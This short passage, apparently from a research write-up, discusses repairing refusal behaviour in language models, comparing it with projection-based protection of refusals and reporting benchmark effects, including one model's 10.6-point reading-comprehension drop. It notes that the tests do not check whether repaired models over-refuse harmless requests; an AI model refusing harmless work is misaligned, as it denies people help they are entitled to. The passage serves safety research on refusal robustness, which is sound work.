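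Repairing refusals takes the same kind of data as protecting them by projection, but apparently very little of it. The repair left scores on general tests mostly unchanged, although one model lost 10.6 points in reading comprehension. Those tests don't measure whether the repaired models now also refuse harmless requests.
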